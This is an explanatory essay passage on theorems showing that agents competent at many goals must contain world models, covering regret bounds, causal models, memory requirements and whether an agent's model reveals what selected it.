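Each try adds two sub-goals, pushing the door and getting a particular result, so ten tries plus the button press give a depth of 21. If δ is 0.2, the robot may choose the worse bet when that bet is at least 80% as likely to win as the better one. The formula then allows an error of 0.16 for the door. This bound is loose, since a switch at 7 is possible only for probabilities between about 0.62 and 0.76.

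With 1,000 tries instead of ten, the bound falls to 0.016. An observer could infer the probability this accurately even from an agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible agent, but would need bets on 80,000 tries. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

Rare events are harder to recover. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, ten tries allow an error of about 0.01, ten times the probability itself, even with no regret. An agent can therefore be competent at moderately deep goals and have almost no information about rare events.

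Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents estimated transition probabilities from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, then used those estimates to plan. The procedure had access only to the agents' policies. With goals of depth 10, the average error was 0.171 for agents with the shortest walks and 0.066 for those with the longest. With goals of depth 600, the errors were 0.155 and 0.031. Deeper goals reduced the error only slightly for agents with the shortest walks, presumably because the procedure was accurately recovering the agents' mistaken estimates.

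Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked when average regret was low, which is encouraging. But the experiment doesn't test whether competent agents need a model, because the researchers built one into every agent.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Some agents only pursue goals that they must achieve with their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for all such goals can't be used to bound any transition probability. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. For example, pushing a door is better than pulling it whether the probabilities of opening it are 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.07 and 0.02.

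The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are. This is like explaining an artifact by a constant objective. Excluding such environments doesn't help, because we can blend one with a tiny share of the true environment. The best actions are then the same as in the true environment, but the probabilities can still take almost any value.

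### What it means to contain a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that agents can behave intelligently by reacting to what they perceive. Richens and colleagues reply that no agent can become competent at a wide range of long tasks without learning a model of the world. They acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the policy contains the information in such a model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, although no part of it looks like a model.

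In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that, under several strong assumptions, it shows only that the regulator's policy involves no randomness. A regulator that always does the same thing would therefore count as a model. Their own theorem is more convincing because the recovered probabilities can be used to predict what the environment will do.

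The procedure recovers the true probabilities only if the agent is competent. If the agent instead acts nearly optimally according to its own model, which may be wrong, the procedure recovers that model.

### Agents that adapt to changing conditions

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem about agents that face changing conditions rather than changing goals. Suppose a program has to judge whether patients have an infection that causes fever. If a hospital gives everyone a drug that lowers their temperature, a normal temperature no longer suggests that a patient is healthy. If fever instead caused the infection, the drug would also prevent infections. Past records could look the same in both cases, so a program that adjusts correctly to such changes must have information about which causes which.

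Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, that the observer knows what counts as success, and that the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. The agent must also decide optimally after any change that sets or shifts a variable regardless of the others, and after random mixtures of such changes. For almost all tasks of this kind, its decisions then determine the causal relationships and probabilities of all the variables that influence success. The observer finds them by varying the mixture until the agent's decision changes, much as with the robot's bets. If the agent has a small regret, the errors grow in proportion to it, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

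Pursuing many goals in one environment requires less causal knowledge. If a state consists of two variables, an agent can plan for any goal once it knows how the whole state responds to its actions. It doesn't need to know which variable influences the other within the same time step.

### Average regret, memory and modules

Few real agents could meet a regret bound on every goal. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Aran Nayebi instead limits the average regret over a specified family of bets, and also allows random policies. Suppose that an event has a probability of 0.8 and the agent bets against it one time in ten. It wins with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so its regret is 7.5%. In general,

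regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m),

where w is the probability of choosing the worse bet and m is the distance between the event's probability and one half. An agent with low average regret must therefore bet correctly on most questions that aren't close to a coin toss.

If the agent sees the full state, an observer can again estimate the transition probabilities. But because the assumption is weaker, the bound on the average error includes a term larger than the average regret, however deep the goals are. For example, an agent that bets wrongly on every question about one transition in twenty has an average regret of at most 5%, and deeper goals won't reveal the probabilities of those transitions.

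Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the state, a case that Richens and colleagues left open. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to such agents and to random policies, with a weaker requirement of generality. Nayebi shows that simple bets for or against an event aren't enough to recover its probability in this setting, since probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 can lead to the same bets. The observer has to offer a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds, and vary those odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

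Low regret can also require memory. Suppose that two equally common histories end with the same observation, but an event has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. An agent that can't remember which history occurred wins half its bets on average, while one that remembers wins 90%. Forgetting causes a regret of 44%. If the right bet depends on a hidden condition, such as whether food is scarce, the agent's memory has to track that condition too. Nayebi compares variables that track such conditions to emotions, but doesn't claim that the agent feels anything.

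The modularity result shows that when tasks fall into separate blocks, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that matter within each block. A single undivided memory that records everything would also meet this requirement, so finding separate modules in an agent is not enough to infer that its tasks came in separate blocks.

Nayebi also proves that some facts about the environment can't be inferred even from an optimal policy. Suppose a hidden flip of a fair coin determines whether each of two actions succeeds. In one world, both actions succeed on heads. In another, one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Each action succeeds half the time in both worlds, so the same policies are optimal. The worlds differ only in what would have happened if the agent had chosen the other action.

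### Reading the theorems backwards

These theorems also let us infer something about the process that produced an agent from a model the agent lacks. Suppose a robot bets as if the sticky door opened half the time. It switches to "at most r" at r = 5, where it wins with a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.85, a regret of 82%. A process that came close to the optimum on these bets wouldn't have produced this robot if a better one was available.

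An accurate model doesn't support the opposite inference, that the process selected the agent for competence over a wide range of goals. The agents in the experiment by Richens and colleagues provide a counterexample. They all used the same kind of planner, and what they learned was a table of transition probabilities that fitted a random walk. Let the configuration space contain every possible table, each with this planner attached. With ideal planning, the correct table is then optimal for at least three objectives:

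- predicting the next state accurately;
- winning bets about repeated tries;
- succeeding at all goals up to some large depth.

Only the last of these covers a wide range of goals. Prediction isn't a trivial objective either, because the correct table is the only optimum under a suitable measure of accuracy.

The researchers supplied the planner, so prediction didn't select the whole agent. If the candidates had included tables without planners, prediction would have given no reason to prefer an agent that can plan. But an observer who studies only the finished agent can't tell whether the process selected the planner or every candidate already had one.

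The objective that rewards bets is also much narrower than the abilities it selects for. For each transition (a combination of state, action and next state), the theorem's proof uses only n either-or goals, where n is now the number of tries. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transitions, so with ten tries, 20,000 goals would be enough. These goals are all the same kind of bet, but an agent that does well at them must have an approximate model of the environment that could in principle support planning for any other goal.

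Richens and colleagues apply this idea to evolution. Other researchers have suggested that human cognitive abilities arose from particular pressures, such as uncertain resources or complex societies. Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation tasks could explain these abilities instead, if failure was too dangerous for animals to learn by trial and error. This is a good argument against the view that social life was necessary, but it doesn't show that navigation was responsible, because several pressures might each have been sufficient.

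Richens and Everitt also prove a result in the other direction, that an accurate causal model is sufficient for finding good decisions under changing conditions. This result concerns what someone could do with the model, not what selected the agent.

### What a converse would have to prove

A converse would have to specify a class of objectives and a set of candidates in advance, then show that whenever an objective in the class leaves out the relevant range of tasks, some candidate without the model scores higher than every candidate with it. A tie isn't enough, because the process could then produce an agent with a model that its objective didn't require.

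A corollary in *What Capable Agents Must Know* nearly supplies the missing step. It shows that two agents with almost no regret on the same tasks have equivalent memories if both memories are minimal. A minimal memory separates two histories only if the correct verdict on some bet in the family (for, against or too close to call) differs between them. So if we know that a memory is minimal, every distinction in it is evidence that some task depended on that distinction. But the corollary assumes minimality and doesn't show that selection produces it.

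Selection could produce it if the objective penalised memory. Suppose the objective is the average success rate minus 0.001 for each distinct memory state. In the earlier example, remembering which history occurred raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9. If a share s of all tasks consists of that bet, and no other task uses the distinction, remembering raises the average success rate by 0.4 × s. This gain offsets the 0.001 penalty for the extra state only if s is at least 0.0025. Someone who finds the distinction in an optimal agent can then conclude that at least one task in 400 depended on it.

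This is a small artifact theorem, but it works only if the observer knows how heavily the optimisation process penalised memory. Assuming some penalty is reasonable for brains, which use a lot of energy. It is less reasonable for a network of fixed size, because ordinary training may not penalise storing information the network doesn't use. A penalty also doesn't rule out next-state prediction as the objective, since accurate predictions can require the same memory. An observer might therefore learn which facts mattered to the objective without learning whether the process rewarded the agent for acting on them or only for predicting them.
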